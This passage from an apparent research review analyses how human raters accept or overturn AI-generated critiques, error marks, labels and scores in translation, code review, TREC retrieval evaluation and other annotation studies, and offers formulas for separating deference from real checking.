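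The truth is probably somewhere in between. Finding out would require a second group of raters to re-rate the same flagged answers without seeing the critiques. The selection of answers also seems to matter, because the chance of catching a problem increased when the researchers prioritized answers whose critiques had scored highly for quality.

In the other 76 percent of cases, raters read a critic's claim of a problem but did not report one serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Some may have agreed with the comment but considered it minor, so this is not quite an overturn rate. It does show that raters were not marking answers down just because they read a critical comment. The check also had no reference labels, so some of the 24 percent may be good answers that raters marked down because of a persuasive but false critique.

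### Marked errors in translations

Studies of translation evaluation have produced more detailed counts. Their raters are often professional translators, who highlight each error and label it minor or major. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) had GPT-4 highlight errors in English-to-German translations before 21 professional translators reviewed them. The translators could remove, change or add marks, and then scored each translation from 0 to 100 without a suggested score from the AI. The researchers set GPT-4 up to mark too many errors rather than too few, because deleting a false mark is quicker than searching for a missed error.

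Raters who started without AI marks marked an average of 0.45 errors per segment (usually a sentence or short passage). Raters who started from the AI's marks averaged 1.63, close to the AI's own 1.51. Where the AI had marked exactly one error, raters left the segment unchanged 62 percent of the time and removed the mark 28 percent of the time. They added at least one new mark in about a fifth of these segments. Where the AI had marked nothing, they added at least one mark only 12 percent of the time.

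Raters sometimes deleted AI marks they agreed with. The software had no way to move a mark, so a rater who wanted to highlight slightly different words had to delete it and draw a new one. About 23 percent of the marks changed position by no more than 20 characters. Counting deletions and additions can therefore make raters look more critical of the AI than they were. Raters also changed the severity of about 12 percent of the marks, raising it more often than lowering it.

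The AI's total may closely match the raters' total because raters accepted its marks too easily, or because unassisted raters had missed many real errors. Zouhar and colleagues looked for signs of careless acceptance and found that raters made as many edits at the end of the job as at the beginning, so they did not become more passive with practice. Raters could still have accepted too much from the start, so the researchers also planted errors.

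They planted these errors by replacing part of a translation with nonsense. For example, "He postponed the meeting again yesterday" became "He postponed the meeting squirrels are never". The AI's marks did not cover the nonsense, so a rater who only checked what the AI had highlighted would miss it. Each rater saw both the damaged translation and the original, in random order.

| | Without AI marks | With AI marks |
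|---|---|---|
| Rater marked the nonsense | 56% | 71% |
| Rater scored the damaged version lower than the original | 86% | 76% |
| Average score of the original | 79.5 | 75.8 |
| Average score of the damaged version | 52.6 | 52.6 |

Raters with AI marks were more likely to highlight the nonsense, so the marks do not seem to have stopped them from reading the rest of the text. Yet they were less likely to score the damaged version below the original. This seems to be because they gave the intact originals lower scores on average than the other raters did, while both groups gave the damaged versions the same average score. A list of faults made people grade more harshly, as it did with Saunders and colleagues' summaries.

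Raters also seem to have trusted the AI less after it missed the planted nonsense. They accepted 84 percent of its marks in the documents just before these errors and 73 percent in the documents just after. How often raters keep the same assistant's marks can therefore vary considerably with what they have just seen.

Raters with AI marks also agreed with each other more closely, with the correlation between two raters' scores rising from 0.376 to 0.533. But two people who start from the same marks tend to agree even if the marks are wrong. Zouhar and colleagues also acknowledge that using GPT-4 to mark errors may favour translations by GPT-4, which ranked first in both the AI's own ranking and the ranking based on the raters' scores.

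These results don't include a comparison with marks from another person, but *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) does. Professional translators reviewed existing error marks made by themselves, another translator or an AI, and were not told which. The AI marks came from GPT-4 and from a version of Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro trained for the task. The score in this system, called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), is just the sum of the marked errors, weighted mainly by severity, so deleting a single mark changes the verdict.

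The table lists the Chinese-to-English results first, then the English-to-German results. Each figure is a percentage of the original marks.

| Who made the earlier marks | Kept | Changed | Deleted | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same rater | 81.3 / 83.4 | 7.8 / 6.4 | 10.9 / 10.2 | 30.1 / 41.0 |
| Another rater | 61.9 / 67.3 | 12.8 / 11.7 | 25.3 / 20.9 | 59.2 / 54.6 |
| An AI | 48.0 / 47.5 | 23.3 / 27.6 | 28.7 / 24.9 | 173.8 / 202.1 |

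Raters deleted between 25% and 30% of the AI's marks, almost as many of their colleagues' marks, and a tenth of their own. Much of the apparent disagreement with the AI may therefore be the ordinary disagreement between any two translators. The difference was bigger for edits, as raters changed the AI's marks about twice as often as a colleague's. They often seem to have agreed that the AI had found a problem but disagreed about its extent, type or severity.

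The number of added marks looks large mainly because the AI had marked so few errors. Working from scratch, these translators had found 2.7 times as many errors as the AI systems. After deleting some AI marks and adding their own, they ended up with about 2.5 times the AI's total in Chinese to English and 2.8 times in English to German, roughly what they would have found without the AI. In Zouhar and colleagues' study, by contrast, the final total stayed close to the AI's. Both studies used professional translators and data from the same 2023 translation competition, but Riley and colleagues' raters regularly did this kind of error marking, which may have made them less likely to treat the AI's list as complete.

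Riley and colleagues also planted false error marks to test whether raters would delete them. They highlighted one or two words at random, in places where none of three human raters had found a problem, and labelled them as major errors. They mixed these marks in with real ones from a human rater. The median rater kept 8.8 percent of the false marks unchanged in Chinese-to-English translation and 13.5 percent in English-to-German. The researchers had expected raters to keep almost none. The averages were higher, at 12.8 and 24.8 percent, because a few raters kept far more than the rest, including one English-to-German rater who kept 78.8 percent.

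That rater was probably not meaningfully checking the existing marks, which the median doesn't show. A team that wants to know whether its raters check the AI's work has to look at each rater separately. The results for the other raters may also be too optimistic, because a mark that labels a random word a major error is easy to dismiss, while an AI's false marks usually seem at least somewhat reasonable. Raters deleted most of the random marks but only about a quarter of the AI's, perhaps because most of the AI's marks were right or because its wrong ones were more convincing.

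To test whether the AI's marks helped, Riley and colleagues compared the results with a standard made from human marks that a human had reviewed a second time. They measured how often each method agreed with the standard on which of two translations was better, or that the two were equal. When the standard was translators' reviews of their own marks, agreement for English-to-German translations rose from 0.598 for translators working from scratch to 0.632 for those who started from AI marks. For Chinese-to-English translations, it rose only from 0.528 to 0.530. Raters took slightly less time when they started from AI marks than when they worked from scratch.

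### Review comments on real software projects

Outside experiments, the largest source of evidence is code review on GitHub, where AI agents now comment on proposed changes to software. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, up to November 2025. Developers adopted 16.6 percent of the code suggestions from AI agents, compared with 56.5 percent of those from human reviewers.

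The researchers counted a comment as successful only if a later edit addressed it and survived into the final version of the project. If the comment included replacement code, the new lines had to be more like the suggestion than the original. If the comment was only in words, a language model judged whether the edit addressed it, and the researchers agreed with the model in all 50 cases they checked. When developers closed a proposed change without merging it, every comment on it counted as unsuccessful, even if the comment was good.

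The gap between AI and human suggestions doesn't necessarily mean the AI's were worse. Human reviewers choose which problems are worth raising, and a developer may find it more awkward to ignore a colleague who has to approve the change than to ignore an AI agent. Zhong and colleagues found that 85 to 87 percent of the conversations an AI agent started ended after its first comment.

A different definition gives a very different rate. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, studied comments by Copilot, Cursor and Codex in 341 Python projects. They counted a comment as useful if a person had marked the discussion as resolved or had replied that the issue was fixed. By that definition, 37,512 of the 53,086 comments (71 percent) were useful. The projects and AI agents differed from those in Zhong and colleagues' study, but the definition probably explains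 much of the difference, because a developer can mark a discussion as resolved with one click, without changing any code.

The same number can mean different things in different papers. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) reports that developers at one company "accepted and implemented" 73.8 percent of an AI reviewer's comments.

*AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) also cites this figure, describing it as the share of comments "resolved". It warns that applying a suggested edit, closing a discussion and fixing the problem are separate outcomes.

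None of these outcomes shows whether the developer thought the comment was correct. Developers may apply a suggestion they consider pointless because that is quicker than arguing, or make a change they had already planned. They may also agree with a comment but leave the code alone because the problem is minor or belongs in a separate change. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) observes that a comment followed by a code change shows only that there was a response.

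Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of unresolved comments to learn why developers hadn't resolved them. The most common reasons were that the AI's suggestion was wrong and that the developer had written the code that way on purpose. In the second case, the AI may have described the code accurately but lacked information about what the developer wanted. These reasons cover only a small share of unresolved comments, since only 1,056 of 15,652 received any reply.

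Measuring correctness requires judging the comments themselves. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) did this for ChatGPT's reviews of 179 proposed changes and found that about 40 percent of the issues raised by ChatGPT but not by human reviewers were meaningful. That figure doesn't measure whether developers would have acted on those issues. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) used a language model to assess both whether a comment was valid and whether developers had addressed it. With both assessments, researchers can count how often developers act on bad advice and ignore good advice.

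Different measures of how OpenAI's developers respond to the company's own code reviewer give very different figures. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) presents automated review as a response to AI systems that write more code than people can thoroughly check. In a talk of the same title, Trębacz (2025) said the system reviews every proposed change inside OpenAI and that over 80 percent of developers' reactions to it are positive. Developers there change their code in response to 52.7 percent of its comments, according to a second-hand summary, ZenML's *deploying agentic code review at scale with gpt 5 codex*. Trębacz also named over-reliance as a risk. If developers began applying the reviewer's suggestions without checking them, the share of comments they act on would rise.

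## How often people replace a ready-made label or score

When the AI supplies a whole label or score, researchers can directly count how often raters overturn it, but the meaning of that count depends on whether the AI or the rater judged first.

### Does the source support the sentence?

Many AI systems answer questions by searching for documents and citing them sentence by sentence, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A citation is useful only if the document supports the sentence. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested this in 2024 at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), its yearly evaluation of search systems. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 45 submissions.

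NIST's assessors read a sentence and the first passage it cited, typically 500 to 1,000 characters long, and chose one of three labels. "Full support" means the passage backs everything in the sentence, "partial support" means it backs only some of it, and "no support" means it backs none of it. On 22 topics, the assessors chose a label without seeing one first. On 14 other topics, they saw a label from GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, and could keep it or change it. GPT-4o gave no reasons, so the assessors could check its label only by reading the passage.

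The assessors' labels matched GPT-4o's in 56 percent of the 6,742 judgments they made from scratch and 72 percent of the 4,165 they made by editing its labels. The assessors therefore overturned 28 percent of the labels they saw. They disagreed with GPT-4o in 44 percent of the from-scratch judgments, which gives a rough idea of how often people disagree with it when they work alone.

Some of the 16-point difference may come from easier questions or more lenient assessors, because the two sets of judgments covered different topics. People and GPT-4o disagree most about partial support, and the published counts show that GPT-4o used that label a little less often on the edited topics (32 percent of judgments, against 36 percent). If the from-scratch assessors had faced the edited topics' mix of labels and had disagreed with each label as often as they actually did, they would still have matched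 GPT-4o only about 57 percent of the time. The mix of labels therefore explains about one of the 16 points. Other differences between the topics could explain more, and with only 14 topics in one group, a few unusual ones could noticeably change the result. Much of the difference is probably a shift towards the AI, but the study cannot show how much.

The figures below, calculated from the same counts, show the share of each kind of GPT-4o label that the assessors disagreed with.

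| GPT-4o's label | Assessors could not see it | Assessors could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 34% | 24% |
| Partial support | 67% | 41% |
| No support | 24% | 16% |
| All labels | 44% | 28% |

Disagreement fell most for partial support, the label most open to argument, while the most extreme disagreements hardly changed. When GPT-4o's label was "full support", assessors chose "no support" about 13 percent of the time whether or not they could see that label. They chose "partial support" 21 percent of the time when they couldn't see the label, but only 11 percent when they could. Thakur and colleagues conclude that assessors who saw the labels tended to agree with GPT-4o unless its label was obviously wrong.

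Assessors may have made many of those "obvious mistakes" themselves. One answer stated that Taylor Swift's romance with Joe Jonas was age-appropriate because both were 19. The cited timeline gives both ages and calls the romance age-appropriate, but an assessor chose "no support" where GPT-4o had chosen "full support". The researchers found that assessors sometimes missed statements in the middle or at the end of a passage, and sometimes seemed to rely on what they already knew about the topic. GPT-4o made other kinds of mistakes, such as confusing police with security specialists or overlooking a claim at the end of a sentence.

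To find out whether GPT-4o or the assessors were right more often, Thakur and colleagues randomly drew about 15 disagreements from each topic, 537 in all, and had an independent person judge them again. On the edited topics, this person chose GPT-4o's label 52 percent of the time, the assessor's 37 percent, and the third label 11 percent. On the from-scratch topics, the person chose GPT-4o's label 51 percent of the time and the assessor's 31 percent.

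The assessors overturned 28 of every 100 labels they saw. If the independent judge was always right, about 15 of those changes replaced a right label with a wrong one, about 10 corrected a wrong label, and about three replaced one wrong label with another. Under that assumption, leaving every label alone would have produced four or five more right answers per 100.

One person's opinion is weak evidence for that conclusion, especially on items chosen because others had disagreed about them. The researchers also had another AI model, Llama 3.1 405B, judge the same items. It agreed with GPT-4o even more strongly, but two language models may make the same mistakes. Nobody re-judged the labels on which the assessors and GPT-4o agreed, so we can't calculate what share of GPT-4o's wrong labels the assessors caught.

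### Grading search results

A RAG system first has to find relevant passages, and TREC 2024 tried AI help with grading those too. In the study by Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, a tool called UMBRELA used GPT-4o to grade each passage from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). NIST's assessors worked in one of three ways, each on its own set of topics:

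- On 27 topics, they graded everything without AI help.
- On 29 topics, they graded only the passages to which the AI had given at least a 1, but did not see its grades.
- On 30 topics, they graded only such passages and also saw the grades. The passages came in batches, and the assessor learned, for example, that the AI had found everything in this batch highly relevant.

Assessors who saw the grades received an average of 195 passages per topic and called 46 of them irrelevant. The AI had given all 195 at least a 1, so the assessors overturned 24 percent of its grades this way, and more in total because they also moved passages between grades 1, 2 and 3. Assessors who received the same kind of pre-selected passages without grades called 52 out of 188 irrelevant, or 28 percent. Seeing the grades seems to have made little difference to how often assessors called a passage irrelevant, although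 the topics again differed between the two groups.

Seeing the AI's grade may have mattered more at the top of the scale. Assessors who saw the grades lowered about 30 percent of the AI's 3s to a 2, while assessors without AI help gave a 2 to about 43 percent of the passages the AI had graded 3. Complete reversals were rare. Of roughly 600 passages with a visible grade of 3, assessors called only four irrelevant. They raised 75 passages from a 1 to a 3, about 2 percent of those the AI had graded 1.

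Some of these disagreements are about what the searcher wanted. For a query about how people should dispose of electronic devices, the AI gave a 3 to a page about recycling batteries and light bulbs, and the assessor gave it a 0. For a query about what Marius changed in the Roman Empire, the search returned a list of clues that described Marius accurately without naming him. The AI identified him and gave the page a 3, but the assessor gave it a 0. A searcher who didn't already know about Marius might well agree with the assessor.

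On the AI-assisted topics, assessors never saw the passages that the AI graded 0, so they could not overturn those grades. On a topic without AI help, an assessor gave the top grade to a passage about cancer in people of Eastern European Jewish heritage, although the query asked about cancer rates on "the east coast". The AI had given it a 0, and the researchers thought the AI was right. But if the AI wrongly discarded a good passage on an assisted topic, an overturn rate calculated only from the passages people saw would leave out that error.

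Upadhyay and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether human editing improves the ranking of search systems. They ranked the systems once by the assessors' grades and once by the AI's, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when rankings are identical. For rankings on a single topic, based on each system's top 20 results, tau was typically 0.55 without AI help, 0.62 with hidden grades and 0.72 with visible ones. But when they averaged each system's scores over all topics before ranking, tau was between 0.87 and 0.89 in all three groups. Visible grades brought people closer to the AI on individual topics without noticeably changing which systems ranked highest overall. The researchers concluded that paying people to edit the AI's grades had no obvious benefit for ranking systems.

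They did not have two people grade the same topics, so nobody knows how many of the overturned grades reflect ordinary disagreement between assessors. The share could be large, as it was in Riley and colleagues' translation study.

In the next edition of TREC, assessors no longer edited support labels. According to *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026), the labels came either entirely from assessors or entirely from GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. Assessors still edited "nuggets", short AI-written facts that a good answer should contain. They could reword or split nuggets or change their importance, but these edits count as amending and give no overturn rate.

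The 28 percent figure may not be typical. In a new task in 2025, teams submitted automatic relevance grades, on a five-point scale, for longer, many-sided questions. The best submissions agreed with human assessors only 30 to 34 percent of the time. An assessor who saw grades like these would have to overturn most of them or accept many that they would not have given alone.

### Suggested labels for subjective questions

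*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) avoided the problem of different topics by giving separate groups the same material, either with or without AI suggestions. In total, 410 online workers labelled 400 quotes from recorded community conversations. Half the quotes came from New York discussions about vaccines and community resources during the COVID-19 pandemic, and half from Boston discussions before the city's 2021 mayoral election. The workers chose every theme that applied from a fixed list, which included "vaccine hesitancy" and "housing affordability". Five workers judged each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

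Some workers saw a list of suggested themes, and others saw a form with the AI's choices already highlighted. GPT-4 made most of the suggestions, and Llama 3.1 70B made them in one replication. Workers who saw suggestions adopted them so often that the distribution of labels changed significantly. Their majority labels also overlapped more with the AI's labels than the majority labels of workers who had no help. Because the quotes were the same, this is much clearer evidence of a shift towards the AI than the TREC figures.

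Majority voting can magnify such a shift. Suppose each of five workers, working alone, has a 40 percent chance of choosing "vaccine hesitancy" for a quote. At least three of them will then choose it about 32 percent of the time. If a suggestion raises each worker's chance to 60 percent, a majority will choose it about 68 percent of the time. The chance that the final label is "vaccine hesitancy" therefore rises by about 36 percentage points, compared with 20 points for each worker.

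The shift can distort results when researchers use the labels to test AI models. Schroeder and colleagues found that models' measured performance rose significantly when scored against the AI-assisted labels. For example, if a model's labels match the unassisted majority on 60 of 100 quotes and the assisted majority on 80, its score rises by 20 points even though the model hasn't changed. Another model that labels quotes differently could lose points on the same test, even if people working alone would have agreed with it more often than with the first model.

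The higher score is not necessarily misleading, since some suggestions may have helped workers notice themes they had overlooked. But there was no clear reference label to check against, because workers without AI help showed only low or medium agreement with each other in a preliminary exercise.

The workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions showed no obvious signs of carelessness. On the New York quotes, they spent between 66 and 79 seconds per quote, compared with 54 seconds for unassisted workers, though they also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. They reported more confidence in their answers than unassisted workers and did about as well on test questions meant to check that they understood the task. However, those questions used only labels on which nearly everyone had agreed beforehand, so a worker could pass them and still defer to the AI on every difficult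 quote.

*Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019) reached a more reassuring conclusion. Annotators labelled the reasoning steps in specialist texts, with or without suggestions from a program that the researchers called mediocre. In one of the two fields, annotators with suggestions marked more passages as "hypothesis generation", as the program tended to do. The researchers nevertheless considered the bias negligible, and the suggestions sped up the work. Weak suggestions may have been easier to reject than fluent ones from GPT-4, or the annotators may have had firmer views of their own, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to tell.

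### Reconsidering after a disagreement

In the TREC and labelling studies, people saw the AI's verdict from the start. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, asked for people's verdicts first. Their 58 raters, mostly graduate students, looked at pairs of chatbot answers and chose the better one, and GPT-4 judged the same pairs. When a rater's choice differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed the rater GPT-4's judgment and asked whether it was reasonable. Raters called it reasonable in 75 percent of these cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34 percent.

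So in about two-thirds of the disagreements, raters would have overturned GPT-4's verdict even after considering it. In at least 41 percent (75 minus 34), they called its judgment reasonable but still preferred their own. These responses are consistent, because a rater can see why someone else would prefer the longer of two good answers and still prefer the shorter one.

The two-thirds figure is not comparable to TREC's 28 percent because it leaves out cases where the rater and GPT-4 agreed from the start. Raters and GPT-4 disagreed on about a third of comparisons when ties counted as a possible verdict. If raters had kept their own choice in two-thirds of those, they would have overturned GPT-4 in about 22 percent of all comparisons.

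This procedure could only increase agreement with GPT-4, because it gave raters a reason to reconsider when they disagreed with GPT-4 but not when they had made the same mistake. Raters also only said whether they would switch, which is easier than switching. There were no reference labels to show whether the switches would have been improvements. Some might not have been, since Zheng and colleagues found that wrong answers to elementary maths problems sometimes misled GPT-4 when it judged them, even though it could solve the problems itself.

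### Expert scores for teaching videos

Dong and colleagues asked twelve experts with teaching experience to score 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, including factual accuracy, visual design and pacing. The experts then saw scores and rationales from an AI judge built on Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores to introduce errors. The experts rated their agreement with each AI score from 1 to 5 and could revise any of their own scores, whether or not they had disagreed with the AI. The instructions warned them that the AI could be wrong, but did not mention the altered scores.

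Each planted score differed from the AI's real one by at least two points. After discarding cases that an expert could not have verified from the video, the researchers had 26 planted errors. The experts flagged 44 percent of them, by giving an agreement rating of 1 or 2, and also flagged 10 percent of the AI scores that were right. Larger errors were easier to notice, but the experts still flagged only 55 percent of the planted scores that were four points off. They caught undeserved praise more often (51 percent) than undeserved criticism (40 percent). The translators in Riley and colleagues' study typically rejected far more of the planted error marks, but such marks were easier to dismiss than a harsh score for pacing.

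Experts revised their own scores in only 21 percent of ratings where the AI's score was a planted error and 17 percent where it was right. These figures don't measure how often experts overturned the AI's verdict, because an expert who kept a score may have either agreed with the AI or rejected its score. For example, an expert who gave a video 4 for pacing and kept that score accepted the AI's verdict if the AI also gave it a 4, but overturned it if the AI's score was a planted 2. Separating the two cases requires comparing each final score with the AI's, which other researchers could do because Dong and colleagues have released the individual ratings.

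Experts can also revise a score without deferring to the AI. Of the revisions at planted errors, only 17 percent moved towards the planted score and away from the reference label. These revisions accounted for about 11 of 312 ratings. The planted errors therefore misled experts very rarely, even though the experts flagged fewer than half of them. This may be because the experts had already given their own scores, which they kept when they failed to notice a planted error.

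Where the AI was right, all the revisions fell on 19 percent of the 80 items, or about 15. The experts revised 17 percent of their 960 ratings, or about 163, and 15 items rated by 12 experts each have only 180 ratings. So the experts changed roughly nine in ten of their scores on those items and none on the other 65. Twelve people deciding independently would not usually produce such an all-or-nothing pattern. It could arise if the AI pointed out a clear mistake that everyone had missed. In a video about meiosis, for instance, the narration placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of the cell cycle, and all 12 experts had accepted the explanation until the AI flagged the mistake. The researchers also mention a discussion among the experts, which could have produced the same pattern if it took place before they revised their scores.

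The few revisions brought the experts' scores closer to the reference labels. On the 86 items with unaltered AI scores, their average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. Since experts revised only about one score in six, each revision cut the error by roughly 0.8 points on average. But a single researcher had set the reference labels after reading the AI's comments, which may have biased the labels towards the AI. When Dong and colleagues used reference labels based only on the experts' blind scores, the improvement shrank to between 0.05 and 0.10 points.

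The smaller figures may understate the improvement, because those references repeat any error that all the experts made when scoring blind. If all 12 experts missed the error about DNA replication, for example, an expert who later corrects that mistake appears to get worse. The 0.14 figure may overstate the improvement, and some of the improvement could also come from the second look alone.

### Comparing the overturn rates

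Only the two TREC studies give overturn rates in the strict sense, and the figure for relevance grades is a minimum. The percentage from Zheng and colleagues covers only cases of disagreement, and the percentages from Dong and colleagues count changes to the expert's own score.

| Study | Task | What raters saw | Who judged first | Share overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thakur and colleagues | Decide whether a passage supports a sentence | GPT-4o's label, without reasons | AI | 28% |
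| Upadhyay and colleagues | Grade a passage's relevance to a query | Passages in batches, with the AI's grade for each batch | AI | At least 24% |
| Schroeder and colleagues | Choose the themes that apply to a quote | Suggested or highlighted themes | AI | Majority labels moved towards the AI's |
| Zheng and colleagues | Choose the better of two chatbot answers | GPT-4's judgment, only after a disagreement | Rater | About 66% of disagreements, by raters' stated intentions |
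| Dong and colleagues | Score teaching videos from 1 to 5 | The AI's score and rationale, with some scores altered | Rater | Unclear; experts revised 17% of their scores where the AI was right and 21% at planted errors |

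## Whether the accuracy gain comes from deference

Raters can improve by copying an assistant that is more accurate than they are, so a rise in accuracy doesn't show that anyone checked the assistant's work. Researchers can learn more by scoring raters separately on the items the assistant got right and the items it got wrong.

### When raters improve on the assistant

Suppose every item has two possible verdicts, such as "secure" and "insecure", and the assistant is right on a share *p* of the items. Raters overturn a share *c* of its right verdicts and a share *w* of its wrong ones. Overturning a right verdict always creates an error here, and overturning a wrong one always fixes an error. Raters therefore end up right on the right verdicts they leave alone and the wrong verdicts they overturn:

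assisted accuracy = *p* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*) × *w*

Subtracting the assistant's own accuracy leaves what the raters contributed:

assisted accuracy − *p* = (1 − *p*) × *w* − *p* × *c*

Raters are more accurate than the assistant only if *w*, the share of its wrong verdicts they overturn, is more than *p*/(1 − *p*) times *c*, the share of its right verdicts they overturn, where *p* is the assistant's accuracy. If the assistant is right half the time, raters only need to overturn its wrong verdicts at a higher rate than its right ones. If it is right 90 percent of the time, *w* has to be more than nine times *c*. At 98 percent the factor is 49, so raters who overturn 3 percent of the right verdicts will do worse than the assistant even if they overturn every wrong one.

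The raters in the invented table of 200 items failed this test. Their assistant was right 80 percent of the time, so the factor was four, but their *w* was only 3.5 times their *c*. Their final accuracy was 79 percent.

On items with more than two possible answers, a rater can replace one wrong answer with another. The formula still works if *w* counts only the wrong verdicts that raters replace with the right answer, which makes the test harder to pass.

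### Where the gain over unassisted raters comes from

The comparison with unassisted raters needs two more numbers: *a*, their accuracy on the items the assistant gets right, and *b*, their accuracy on the items it gets wrong. The gain from assistance is then

gain = *p* × (1 − *c* − *a*) + (1 − *p*) × (*w* − *b*)

The part of the formula before the plus sign comes from items where the AI is right, and the part after it comes from items where the AI is wrong. If *w* is smaller than *b*, the raters are over-relying on the assistant.

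Suppose an AI assistant judges 1,000 items and gets 90 percent right. Raters overturn 5 percent of its right verdicts and 40 percent of its wrong ones. Without its help, raters would correctly judge 78 percent of the items it gets right and 48 percent of the items it gets wrong.

| Right answers | AI right (900 items) | AI wrong (100 items) | All 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters alone | 702 | 48 | 750 |
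| Raters with the AI | 855 | 40 | 895 |
| Gain in percentage points | +15.3 | −0.8 | +14.5 |
| AI alone | 900 | 0 | 900 |

With AI help, accuracy rises from 75 to 89.5 percent, just below the 90 percent the AI would have scored alone. The raters overturned 85 of the AI's verdicts, 45 of which had been right.

When an assistant is usually right, most of the room for improvement is on the items it gets right. Even perfect raters would gain 19.8 points on those items and only 5.2 on the rest, so the +15.3 and the −0.8 don't show that these raters mostly deferred.

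### Deference and checked acceptance

When the assistant is right, a rater who trusts it and a rater who checks its claim can both accept its verdict, and they then add equally to the accuracy gain on those items. Their results differ on the items the assistant gets wrong.

The worked example allows a rough test for deference. Suppose the raters had deferred on a random share of items and judged the others as they would have alone. To raise their accuracy from 78 to 95 percent on items the AI got right, they would have had to defer about 77 percent of the time. They would then have overturned only about 11 percent of the wrong verdicts. They actually overturned 40 percent, so random deference can't be the whole explanation.

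The accuracy gain might come from selective deference, where raters keep their own answer when they feel sure of it and take the assistant's answer the rest of the time. Such raters will overturn many wrong verdicts without examining the assistant's reasons, because *w* then depends on what they already knew. Selective deference works as long as raters know things the assistant doesn't, and stops working as assistants improve.

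To rule this out, researchers need either items that raters know nothing about or records of what raters did before accepting a verdict, such as the pages they opened and the tests they ran. Researchers can also prevent deference to a verdict by hiding it and showing raters only the evidence, as Jain and colleagues did.

### Two suggestions on hard questions

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports the numbers needed to work out how much of the accuracy gain comes from deference. The researchers collected questions from nine sources, including graduate-level science, logic puzzles and reading comprehension on full-length stories. Some items were transcripts of an AI assistant at work, and the rater had to say whether the assistant's behaviour was suspicious. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and its most common answer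 counted as its verdict.

They then selected the questions on which the model was least confident, since human help should be most valuable there. This left 122 test questions, of which GPT-5-mini had answered 46 correctly. Raters saw two likely answers from the model, each with a short explanation, and then gave their own answer. A separate group had answered the same questions without these suggestions. The analysis used three people's answers per question in each group.

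| | AI right (46 items) | AI wrong (76 items) | All 122 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters without suggestions | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
| Raters with suggestions | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |
| Difference in points | +17.4 | +5.3 | +9.9 |
| Share of the overall gain, in points | +6.6 | +3.3 | +9.9 |

About two-thirds of the accuracy gain came from the items the AI judged correctly, although these were only 38 percent of the total. The improvement on the other items could easily be chance (p = 0.21). Xu and colleagues conclude that the AI's suggestions helped mainly because raters adopted correct ones, and they call this pattern over-reliance.

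The evidence for over-reliance is weaker than it sounds. Raters with suggestions did no worse than the unassisted group on the items the AI got wrong, and may have done slightly better. The two gains differ by 12 points, but the margin of error on that difference is about 14 points if the gains are treated as independent, so the difference itself is uncertain.

The adoption figures look worse, since raters adopted an AI suggestion 77 percent of the time when the AI's verdict was right and 61 percent of the time when it was wrong. But raters who adopted a suggestion when the verdict was wrong were still right 22.0 percent of the time, so some must have adopted the other suggestion, which was sometimes correct.

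Of every 100 answers to items the AI got wrong, about 25 were right. Roughly 13 of those were suggestions raters adopted from the AI, and 11 came from raters who had rejected both suggestions. More than half of the apparent corrections were the AI's alternative answers, so a rater in this design can overturn the AI's verdict by deferring to its second choice.

The extra suggestion also did harm. When the AI was right, raters adopted a suggestion 77 percent of the time but were right only 61 percent of the time, so at least 16 of every 100 answers were wrong suggestions that raters adopted. The 77 percent is therefore not the share of raters who accepted the right verdict. The suggestions also came from a separate prompt that let the model search the web and run code, so the answer listed first may not always have been the verdict the researchers scored.

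The formula for the raters' contribution avoids these problems because it uses only the final answers. Raters ended with a wrong answer on 39.1 percent of the items the AI had right, and with the right answer on 24.6 percent of the items it had wrong. Because the AI's accuracy was only 37.7 percent, they needed to get just 23.7 percent of the items it had wrong right to match it, and they beat it by 0.6 points. If they treated the verdicts of a 90 percent accurate assistant the same way, their accuracy would be about 57 percent. They would probably behave differently on easier questions, but the calculation shows how much their small advantage depended on the AI doing badly.

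Xu and colleagues also read the questions to see where suggestions had helped or hurt. On the long stories, accuracy rose from 35.4 to 54.2 percent, apparently because a suggestion told readers what to look for and they could then find the passage. If so, they were checking suggestions before accepting them. Suggestions seemed to do harm on tedious problems, such as deeply nested logical expressions, which a patient person could solve alone but where a suggestion offered a shortcut. In the larger pool of 191 low-confidence questions, there were 15 where both suggestions were wrong and most raters followed them, although most unassisted raters had answered correctly. On 18 others, both suggestions were wrong but most raters still answered correctly. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers inferred them from the questions rather than from records of what raters did.

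The sample also limits what the experiment can show. Only 46 people saw the suggestions, and none were recruited as experts in the subjects. The comparison group could use the internet and other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI alone, so some of the "unassisted" answers may have had AI help. When the researchers combined three raters' answers by majority vote, the gain shrank from 9.9 percentage points to 3.3, with accuracy rising from 35.2 to 38.5 percent.

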